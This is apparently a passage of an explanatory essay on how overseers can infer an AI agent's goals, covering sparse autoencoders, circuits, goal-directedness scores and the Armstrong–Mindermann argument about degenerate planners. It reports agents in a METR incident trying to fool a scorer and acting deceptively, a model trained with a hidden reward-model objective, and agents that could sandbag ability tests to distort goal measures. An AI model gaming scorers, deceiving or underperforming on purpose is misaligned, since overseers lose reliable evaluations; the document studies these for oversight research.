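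OpenAI's fix would depend on which explanation it acted on. If it believed only that the agents wanted solutions, it might protect its answer keys better, which would do little about agents that can already produce the answers. If it believed that they wanted to fool a scorer, it might remove the impossible tasks or watch for tampering with the scoring.

Neither motive explains everything the agents did. Many shared their discoveries when this didn't help with their own task, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances so that others would learn from the result. "Each agent wants to pass its own task" explains this behavior badly, though somewhat better for agents that thought they had already lost. One of them reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero". An overseer would want the list to include a candidate explanation about helping the group, even though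 only 21 of the 100 agents had the label for it.

Most of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out part of what drove them. METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, and copies of that model had taken part in the incident. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes a footnote in which METR calls one AI-written analysis substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Another commenter objected that METR had no access to the main model involved and apparently could not run experiments that removed one factor at a time. With access, investigators could have told copies of the model in a sealed test that nobody would check their transcripts. An agent that worried only about the scorer should then submit its flag and stop.

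### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who look for explanations inside a network already use frontiers. At each step, a language model represents its text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates these activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as AI regulation. In AuditBench, features on that topic helped the agent find one model's bias against regulation, which it did in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them.

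A common way to train a sparse autoencoder is to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the use of features. A larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate description.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) plots the resulting trade-off. The horizontal axis is L0, the average number of features active at once, and the vertical axis is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The best autoencoders are at the lower left, with few active features and small errors. Each value of λ gives one point, and researchers draw the frontier from these points.

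Other measures can replace the squared error. *AdaptiveK* (2025) also uses the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained and the difference in direction between the original activations and the reconstruction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how much worse the model predicts text, relative to the damage from setting the activations to zero. This measure is closer to what an overseer cares about, because a reconstruction with a small squared error can still lack something the model needs.

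L0, the number of active features, is only a rough measure of simplicity. Specifying which 13 features are active takes about 58 bits in a dictionary of 128 features and about 175 bits in a dictionary of 65,536, although L0 is 13 in both cases.

The frontier moves as methods improve. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstruction at every sparsity level tested on two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. *AdaptiveK* describes its method as going beyond the traditional frontier. A frontier contains only the best candidates tried so far, so a better method replaces the old points. In the same way, better explanations of an AI system's goals could replace every one an overseer has been looking at.

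Better scores on both axes don't guarantee a truer explanation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this on a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of the features well. The paper compares autoencoders trained with the penalty above to TopK, a method that keeps only the k strongest features. The last column shows the share of those 22 features that have a close match in the autoencoder's dictionary.

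| Method | Active features (L0) | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.00309 | 15% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.00334 | 23% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.00515 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.00031 | 11% |

TopK dominates the method in the first row, with fewer active features and a tenth of the error. This much better fit did not help it recover more of the true features. It recovers 11% of them and the first-row method 15%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Among the three autoencoders with the penalty, the one with the largest error recovers the most. Someone choosing by reconstruction error alone would pick TopK and get about 2 of the 22 features right. This is a toy network with three training runs per setting, but researchers can rarely compare a frontier with the truth at all.

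### Circuits

A feature shows what a network represents. To explain how the network computes an answer, researchers look for a *circuit*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as a minimal part of the network that is responsible for a task. They usually remove connections and check whether the rest of the network still performs the task.

The trade-off here is between size and faithfulness. The horizontal axis is the number of connections or components in the circuit. The vertical axis is the share of the full network's performance that the circuit preserves:

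faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full network − nothing)

Each term is a score on the task, and "nothing" means the score with every connection disabled. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full network prefers the right word to the wrong one by 4 points on average, and that this preference falls to 0 with every connection disabled. A circuit of 100 connections that scores 3.2 would have a faithfulness of 80%, and one of 1,000 connections that scores 3.8 would have 95%. Both are on the frontier if no smaller circuit does as well. In practice, scores also depend on what researchers put in place of the disabled connections, such as zeros or average values.

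Even a researcher who settles on a circuit size and level of faithfulness may have several circuits to choose from. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), tested two strategies for explaining a network. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then interprets it. The second starts with candidate algorithms and looks for internal states of the network that play the same causal roles as the algorithms' steps.

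Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

For example, a network that checks whether exactly one of two switches is on might test whether at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might test for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and accept either. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Researchers can look for those steps inside the network, but Méloux and colleagues found that such checks can succeed for more than one algorithm, so looking inside a network does not by itself remove non-identifiability.

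Some questions don't require choosing among the algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. An overseer who trusts one version of a model could use such a method to check the next version for changes, even if nobody can fully explain either. A match would not show that the shared computation is safe.

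### From a computation to a goal

A circuit explains how a network turns certain inputs into certain outputs, while a goal explanation has to predict what the system would try to bring about in untested situations. The rebuilt model with the hidden objective shows how much the two can differ. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature inside it that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a decimal place. The feature also became active on the training documents about reward models. This suggests that the habits share a mechanism, which counts against explaining them as a list of separate quirks.

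But an auditor could not have identified the objective from that feature alone. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes to text about AI. The researchers connected it to reward models because they already knew which objective they had planted, and they were unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

The support agent has the same problem, because a feature that tracks its label would be active on the same tickets as a feature that tracks a solved problem. Researchers could write an artificial ticket in which the customer goes silent and the label appears anyway, then see which features respond. That would help show what the agent represents, but an agent can represent a label without having it as a goal, so they would still have to test its behavior under something like the three-day rule to find out whether the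 label is a goal.

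## Scoring how well a goal fits and how simple it is

There are several reasonable ways to score a candidate goal's fit and its simplicity, and they can rank the same candidates differently.

### Three scores for fit

Suppose the support agent handles ten tickets and can fix each problem itself or pass it to a human. An overseer considers three possible explanations of what it did.

If the agent wants to solve customers' problems, it made the right choice on eight tickets, each worth 1 point against 0 for the wrong choice. On the other two, the choices were nearly equal, and it took the one worth 0.9 points over the one worth 1. If it wants to protect the company's revenue, it made the right choice on nine tickets, again worth 1 point each, but its mistake on the tenth lost the company's largest customer, worth 10 points. If it only wants to reply to every ticket, either choice earns 1 point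 on each ticket.

| The agent wants to … | Best actions taken | Likelihood | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| solve customers' problems | 8 of 10 | 14% | 98% |
| protect revenue | 9 of 10 | 0.1% | 47% |
| reply to every ticket | 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 100% |

The most direct score measures how close the predicted actions are to the observed ones, here by counting how many observed actions were best under the goal. Closeness is harder to define for something like a path. In *Goal-directedness via explanations*, Rogers imagines one prediction that is always a step late and another that is exactly right half the time but sometimes far off. Which is closer depends on how the overseer measures distance.

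The likelihood comes from a model of a noisily rational agent, which usually picks good actions and makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′))

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always chooses the action with the highest reward. The overseer uses the β that makes the observed actions most probable.

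The last score is the reward that the behavior earned under the proposed goal, as a share of the most it could have earned.

Counting actions ranks the revenue goal above the goal of solving problems because it treats losing the largest customer as just one mistake. Counting and reward both rank "reply to every ticket" first because every possible behavior satisfies that goal. But that goal gives the observed behavior a likelihood of only 0.1%, the same as any particular sequence of ten coin tosses. The likelihood under the revenue goal is no higher, because an agent that cared enough about revenue to get the nine small tickets right would almost never have lost the large customer. Likelihood is probably the best default of the three, but it assumes that agents rarely make mistakes that badly set back their own goals.

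### When the agent is bad at getting what it wants

Rogers's wasp makes about the worst mistake it can when it flies into the trap of sugar water. If it could have carried 20 loads of food to its nest that day but drank only one load's worth before it drowned, then under "it wants sugar" it earned 5% of the possible reward, and a noisily rational agent would rarely have flown in. "It wants to be in the trap" does well on all three scores. *Goal-directedness*, the second post of Rogers's sequence, adds the example of a chess program that loses most of its games to a stronger opponent, where "it wants to lose" can fit better than "it wants to win".

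Rogers's fix is to build the explanation in layers. It starts with the overseer's own model of the world, then adds how the agent's model differs, what the agent's goal is, and how limited its knowledge and reasoning are. The one important difference for the wasp is that it overestimates its chance of escaping the trap. Given that belief, flying in is a sensible way to collect food.

Each departure from perfect knowledge and reasoning makes the explanation more complex. Suppose "it wants sugar" takes 12 bits, the mistaken belief another 15, and "it wants to be in the trap" 18. If an overseer saw only the wasp's fatal flight, the trap goal would fit as well as sugar plus the mistaken belief and be 9 bits shorter, so it would dominate. Adding the mistaken belief is justified only if the overseer has also seen the wasp in other situations, such as visiting flowers and returning to its nest,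 because the trap goal fits most of its day badly.

The repair can also explain away too many mismatches between the goal and the behavior. Rogers conjectures that a simple goal can fit any behavior perfectly if one of the other layers is complex enough. Rogers also cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that simplicity alone does not rule out absurd planners, such as one that always does the opposite of what its goal requires. An overseer therefore needs independent evidence about the agent's limits.

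One source of such evidence is a separate test of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy tool to measure the blocks. They had also tested how accurately each model could measure a single block, and they used the results to simulate the best tower a model with that skill could build. Their score is

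(reward earned − reward from random choices) / (best reward the agent's abilities allow − reward from random choices)

For example, suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model has the skill to average 17 cm. If it actually averages 16.4 cm, it scores 0.7. Most of the models tested, which are now old, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

By this measure, a wasp that can't tell a trap from a flower could still score close to 1 for wanting sugar. But an AI agent that deliberately did badly on the ability test would lower the best reward expected of it, so it would look less capable and more committed to the goal than it is.

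The agent's internal activations are another source of evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written as text. They trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal.

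This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only four possible moves, some of the matches would happen by chance. The model's moves also fit the true map better overall (about 87%) than the map the classifier reads (82.5%). When the researchers altered activations in a single layer at the kind of position where the classifier reads the map, the model's moves did not change, so the model may not act on that map. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit than the true map gives by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But an explanation that allows more positions has more chances to be right, so it should count as more complex.

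### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns likelihood into a general score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better a proposed goal predicts behavior than random guessing does.

The main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The researcher first lists the variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The proposed goal gives 1 point for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

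Next, for every level of success the mouse could have, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it. This way, the researcher assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the policy has the same form as that of the noisily rational agent above, with a different β for each level of success.

Finally, the researcher picks the β that predicts the mouse best and compares its predictions with random guesses:

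MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Here π_β(action) is the probability that the policy gives the action the mouse took, and E is the average over the mouse's behavior. If there are several decisions, the terms are summed.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives a policy that does the same, and the average log-probability of the mouse's actions under that policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. On the ten support tickets, "solve customers' problems" would score about 5.0 out of a possible 6.9, and "reply to every ticket" would score 0.

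Choosing β separately for each goal also removes the effect of the reward's scale. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would seem to want it more if the researcher wrote the reward as 2 points instead of 1.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a negative score. An overseer should do this, because otherwise an agent that reliably sabotages a goal would score as high as one that reliably pursues it.

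The goal with the highest score can be narrower than the one the agent is optimizing. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because more kinds of behavior would reach it. A goal that rewarded only the nearest squares kept a high score, because the agent always went to those.

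MEG also can't reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions are connected to its final goal only through an intermediate variable, some goal about that variable scores at least as high as the final goal. If the support agent can affect customer loyalty only by solving problems, no goal about loyalty can score higher than the best goal about solved problems.

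### Does the score measure a property of the agent?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. They point out that a mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, want any cheese or just want to stop being hungry, and that the researcher's definition of the goal determines which of these is scored. They also object that the model describes a single agent. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can become infeasible.

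Their objection about a grid without cheese is weaker. No behavior is better than any other in that grid, so they argue that every mouse counts as pursuing cheese. MEG is 0 there, as it is for any goal the agent can't affect. They respond that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, but an overseer would correctly read a 0 as a lack of evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they already concede part of the argument in their paper. They write that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes, and that a low score may only mean the right variable is missing. Including the wrong variables can make the score meaningless. For example, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model on goals about the text it writes.

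*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends such measures on the grounds that they make the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. That is probably enough for a frontier, because the overseer only has to compare candidates under the same formal model. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept the measures as practical tools if their users state the assumptions. But the comparison can't include goals about a variable that the model leaves out, a limit that also applies to rewards written as programs.

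### Measures of simplicity

An overseer could measure a goal's simplicity by its description length, the number of separate terms in it, or the number of words it takes to state it in English. The table applies all three measures to the five explanations of the support agent's 200 tickets.

| The agent wants to … | Actions predicted, of 200 | Bits | Terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close tickets as fast as possible | 150 | 30 | 1 | 6 |
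| get the label "resolved" | 190 | 38 | 1 | 4 |
| solve customers' problems | 190 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| get the label and keep refunds low | 193 | 70 | 2 | 7 |
| do exactly what the log records | 200 | 317 | 200 | 6 |

The label dominates the solved problem if simplicity is measured in bits, but the reverse is true if it is measured in words. They tie on number of terms, so both are on the frontier under that measure. The overseer would therefore see a different frontier for each measure, although the fit scores are the same.

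Each measure also leaves out some complexity. Counting terms ignores how complicated each term is, and anyone can reduce the count by naming a combination of terms. Word count makes "do exactly what the log records" look simple because the sentence refers to the log without including it. An overseer who accepted that sentence would have only two explanations left on the frontier, the solved problem and the log.

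Reading time is similar to word count but also depends on the reader, who may need longer for "reward model" than for "customer". It is a good measure of the burden an explanation places on a busy overseer. But a short sentence can leave the reader to work out what it implies. Two people who read "it wants to be helpful" may disagree about whether the agent will grant a refund, so the explanation's fit depends on who makes the predictions. Even a short, precise explanation can be useless. The laws of physics can be stated briefly and in principle predict everything the agent does, but nobody could calculate those predictions.

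An explanation's description length depends on the language it is written in. In *Goal-directedness via explanations*, Rogers compares two explanations that each turn one number into another. The first multiplies by 8, and the second multiplies by 3 twice. If the language has basic operations for multiplying by 8 and by 3, the first explanation takes one operation and the second takes two. If it has basic operations for multiplying by 2 and by 3 but not by 8, the first takes three operations and the second still takes two. The second explanation is then the simpler one, although neither explanation's predictions have changed.

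The same thing could happen at the support desk. In the ticket software, the label is a single variable, while a definition of a solved problem might take a page of code. An overseer who writes explanations in the software's language will tend to score goals about labels as simpler.

Andrey Kolmogorov proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between them. But a translator can take thousands of bits, and the label and the solved problem differ by only two bits, so switching languages could reverse their order. An overseer should choose the language before seeing the candidates, then check whether the order holds in another reasonable language.

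Even with a single measure of simplicity, the ranking can depend on how much fit the overseer requires. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. At 85% faithfulness, both models needed circuits of the same size. At 90% and 95%, the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer connections.

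### Fit in new situations

An overseer can build the candidate explanations from the first 100 tickets and score them on the other 100 to expose any that only copy the log.

Held-out tickets are a less reliable test if the overseer tries many candidates on them. If 100 worthless explanations each had a 50% chance of predicting any given ticket, about two of them would get at least 15 out of 20 right by luck. An overseer with a long list should therefore set some tickets aside for a final check.

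More tickets of the same kind can't separate the label from the solved problem, so holding back a whole kind of situation is better, as researchers did with five of the biases in the model with a hidden objective. Otherwise, a high score may not carry over to other situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Agreement on one input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit and the full network can give the same output on an input while computing very different functions.

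No fit score can remove this uncertainty completely, because the data limits what an overseer can infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on a model of the world and derives bounds on what its past behavior can reveal about its behavior in a new environment.

### Averages can hide rare failures

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 tickets and leaks a customer's data on one of them. "It wants to solve customers' problems" could still predict 99.9% of its actions. If describing when the agent leaks data took 35 more bits, and correcting one wrong prediction among 1,000 takes about 11, the longer explanation would have the lower total only if there were at least four leaks. A frontier would include the longer explanation after one leak because it fits better, provided someone had thought of it. But the overseer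 might see little reason to accept 35 more bits for a gain of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

This happens with real explanations of neural networks. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the other errors, the circuit gave the correct name, so it could not explain why the model failed.

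This barely shows in the average because errors are rare. One of their test sets had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that missed every error could agree with the model more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then added 63 components to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the text. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Together, these changes raise overall agreement by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the average alone gave little reason to prefer the larger circuit.

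The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits preserve them less well than right answers. When Gemma 2 answered a set of science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap in such tests arises because models' errors are often close calls, which a small change can reverse. In several settings, the gap shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls.

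A high average can also hide a second influence on an agent's behavior. One of the mazes in Arghal and colleagues' study had a key but no door. The explanation "It wants to reach the exit" correctly predicted 97.2% of the agent's moves, yet the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were toward the key.

An overseer can look for such cases directly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model, and found that two of three published circuits failed on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. Each candidate goal could come with a similar list of the actions it predicted worst. The data leak should be near the top of the list for "it wants to solve customers' problems".

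## Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong goal

Even if an overseer knew exactly what an agent would do in every possible situation and had settled on a measure of simplicity, the simplest explanation that fits the behavior could still attribute the wrong goal to the agent, or even the opposite of the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this about machines that try to learn what humans want, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most of the argument also applies to humans who try to learn a machine's goals.

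### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation of behavior as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps a reward function to a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. So an overseer who watches the support agent solve every problem can still maintain that it wants to annoy customers, by assuming a planner that turns that wish into solving their problems.

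This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from rescaling or shaping a reward, because more observation may not reduce it. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner chooses interactions that reveal more about another agent's reward. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every interaction, so further interactions would add no information.

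The three-day rule also becomes a weaker test. If the support agent keeps working on hard tickets under that rule, it seems to want to solve problems, but it might instead want the label and have a planner that overlooks easy ways to get it. The test distinguishes the two goals only if the overseer assumes the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

### Degenerate pairs

In the earlier support-queue example, the agent's policy π was to clear any backlog and then keep the queue clear. Each row below gives a planner and a reward function that together produce π.

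| Planner | Keep backlog | Clear backlog | Keep queue clear | Let backlog form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore rewards and follow π | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| take the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| take the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| maximize long-run reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| minimize long-run reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. They fit perfectly but reveal nothing about what the agent is after.

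Under this pair, the agent has no goals, because every reward is 0. The planner ignores rewards and has the policy π built in, so it still clears backlogs and keeps the queue clear.

The greedy planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. During a backlog, clearing it gives 1 and keeping it gives 0, so the planner clears it. When the queue is clear, keeping it clear gives 1 and letting a backlog form gives 0, so the planner keeps it clear. According to this pair, the agent wants to do exactly what it does.

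The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. During a backlog, it clears the queue because −1 is lower than 0, and once the queue is clear, it keeps it that way for the same reason. Under this pair, the agent dislikes everything it does and always picks its worst option.

The last two rows show a sensible pair and its opposite. The sensible agent gets 1 for each hour that begins with a clear queue, and it maximizes its long-run total. The opposite agent gets −1 for each of those hours and minimizes its long-run total, so it also keeps the queue clear for as many hours as possible.

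The difference matters once someone uses the reward without its planner, as Bou and colleagues did when they trained a model on a reward they had inferred. A competent agent trained on the rewards in the bottom row would let a backlog form and never clear it. Starting with a clear queue, it would earn 1 point under the sensible reward function, compared with 10 for the original agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards. It implies that for any policy, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If the planner could be anything, behavior can't rule out that reward function.

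### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short piece of code can get π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. It is also easy to turn π into a degenerate pair, such as the greedy planner with a reward function that gives 1 if the action is what π would do and 0 otherwise.

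If the shortest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits and these conversions add 20, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,020 bits, however complicated the policy is.

A sensible pair of planner and reward can be turned into its opposite by adding two instructions, one that reverses the reward's sign and another that makes the planner reverse it back. If these together take 5 bits, the opposite of a 1,200-bit pair takes at most 1,205 bits. Reversing the signs again restores the original, so the opposite can't be more than 5 bits shorter either.

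Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. A limit on the length of the reward function alone would allow a reward that is always 0, and a limit on the planner alone would allow the greedy planner. An overseer could require the two parts to have similar lengths, but that would still allow mixtures of these planners. In the queue example, a planner could ignore rewards during a backlog and be greedy when the queue is clear.

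### How much of this is proved

The result that every reward function has a compatible planner needs no assumption about simplicity. The results about length apply to what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *c-reasonable* language, in which the conversions add at most c bits. They prove that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and every pair is within c bits of the length of its opposite. The proofs are short because the definition already limits how many bits the conversions add.

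They call a looser version of these results semi-formal. It applies to any "reasonable" computer language, a term they don't define. They support it by arguing that ordinary languages can express the conversions in short programs. For example, the greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison. This is convincing for ordinary programming languages, but complexity depends on the language, and someone could design one that writes the sensible pair as a single 0 and makes every other pair extremely long.

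Neither version shows that a degenerate pair is shorter than the sensible one. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their conjecture that a sensible pair is much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative and concern humans. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so picking out the sensible pair may take information that isn't in the behavior. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to derive human preferences from human behavior, though many have tried. This is weak evidence, since a short program can be very hard to find.

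### A goal and its opposite on the frontier

In the invented scores for the support agent's 200 tickets, "get the label" predicted 190 actions and took 38 bits. Pairing "avoid the label" with a planner that always does the opposite of what its goal requires would also predict 190 actions. Suppose this pair takes 41 bits.

A strict frontier would drop the opposite goal because it is three bits longer, but a rule that adds back near-ties would include it. If costs were shorter to write than rewards in the overseer's language, the order could reverse, and the strict frontier would then keep only the opposite goal. The scores measure the planner and the goal together, so the overseer can't tell from them that the goal itself is reversed.

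This can happen anywhere on the frontier, because every candidate predicts some policy, and the same constructions work for that policy even if the agent doesn't quite follow it.

Degenerate explanations may crowd out the sensible ones at perfect fit. A sensible explanation would have to combine a goal with an account of every mistake to predict all 200 actions. If this took 350 bits, "do exactly what the log records" would dominate it, because that fits equally well and takes only 317 bits. If it took 250 bits, it would be simpler than the log explanation, but a degenerate version would take only a few bits more. That version could have no goal and a planner that imitates an agent with the sensible goal and the same mistakes.

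In practice, few teams would put "it wants to annoy customers but always fails" on their list. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions they did not derive from observation. People and language models that write candidate explanations probably apply such assumptions without stating them, so they exclude the absurd pairs before anyone computes a score.

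Those assumptions may suit AI agents poorly. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that people evolved to interpret one another by treating others as human, and that applying this approach to the weather led people to believe in gods.

Less absurd rival explanations are a more realistic danger. A support agent that handles long messages badly might misread them, or it might understand them and prefer to avoid the work. The two explanations could have similar scores, but only the second should make the overseer worry about the agent's goal.

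### Could the sensible explanation be the shortest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are short, but denies that Armstrong and Mindermann have given good reasons to think the sensible pair is longer. Perhaps the shortest program for the policy consists of a sensible planner and a sensible reward function. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that program plus a few extra bits, so the sensible pair would be the shortest even if it were very complex.

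Kokotajlo also objects that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events with initial conditions and laws, but a degenerate theory could begin with an empty void and have one law that lists everything that will ever happen. If such a theory made simplicity useless, simplicity would be useless in physics too.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues for the conjecture more briefly. He says human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behavior, so a program that produces all of them should be longer than one that produces only the behavior. But this assumes that the biases don't follow from the behavior in some simple way. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, the shortest program for the behavior already contains the biases.

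Neither side has a proof, and for AI systems the answer probably depends on the system. A conventional chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. A description of the scoring and the search is far shorter than a list of the program's moves in every possible position, so a sensible explanation of its play may well be close to the shortest. It is much less clear whether a language model has any such division. Kokotajlo expects that the shortest account of a human mind won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and partly for this reason suspects that simplicity is insufficient after all.

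Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the explanation with the opposite goal is only a few bits longer. A search for the single shortest explanation would reject it for its needless reversals, but with a gap that small, a different description language can make it the shorter one. An overseer who keeps near-ties would still see both explanations.

### Restricting the planner

Most methods avoid the problem by restricting what the planner could be. For instance, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) assumes a noisily rational agent with β above 0, which rules out a planner that prefers the worst option.

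*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much depends on this kind of assumption, using 12 kinds of simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or noisy. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from the agents' behavior.

In one version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that the agents were fairly competent. In the other, they skipped this step. They then computed optimal plans for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward those plans earned.

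The version that began by assuming a competent planner earned 86.4% on average, and the version without that assumption earned 2.6%. Yet the second version better predicted the actions of all 12 kinds of agents in new grid worlds. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the first. An overseer who chose by fit would have picked the second version's explanation, even though its goal was nearly useless.

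The 2.6% figure needs some caution because the paper reports the same number for every kind of agent. But a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn shows a similar pattern. It earned 85.0% with the assumption and −3.9% without it, although it predicted actions about equally well in both cases.

A restriction on the planner also has to be roughly right. When Shah and colleagues assumed perfect planning but the agent was noisy, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 8.5% of the maximum. Assuming the right kind of noise raised this to 90.7%. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that methods that use only behavior "inevitably rely on strong assumptions" about how rewards produce that behavior.

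Assuming that the agent is competent also fails to exclude every degenerate explanation. One that remains is that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, which makes it perfectly rational because it gets the highest possible reward at every step. Shah and colleagues avoided this by making rewards depend only on the agent's location, not its actions. An overseer could similarly require goals to be about outcomes, but would then miss an agent that does care about its own actions, such as one that refuses to lie.

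Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known. When Shah and colleagues provided the true rewards for 7,000 of their 8,000 demonstrations, the rewards they inferred for the rest earned 89.5% on average. This method assumes that the agent plans the same way on both kinds of tasks. An AI agent that hid its abilities in tests would violate that assumption.

### Evidence beyond behavior

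Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument assumes that the observer has only the policy. An overseer of an AI system often has more.

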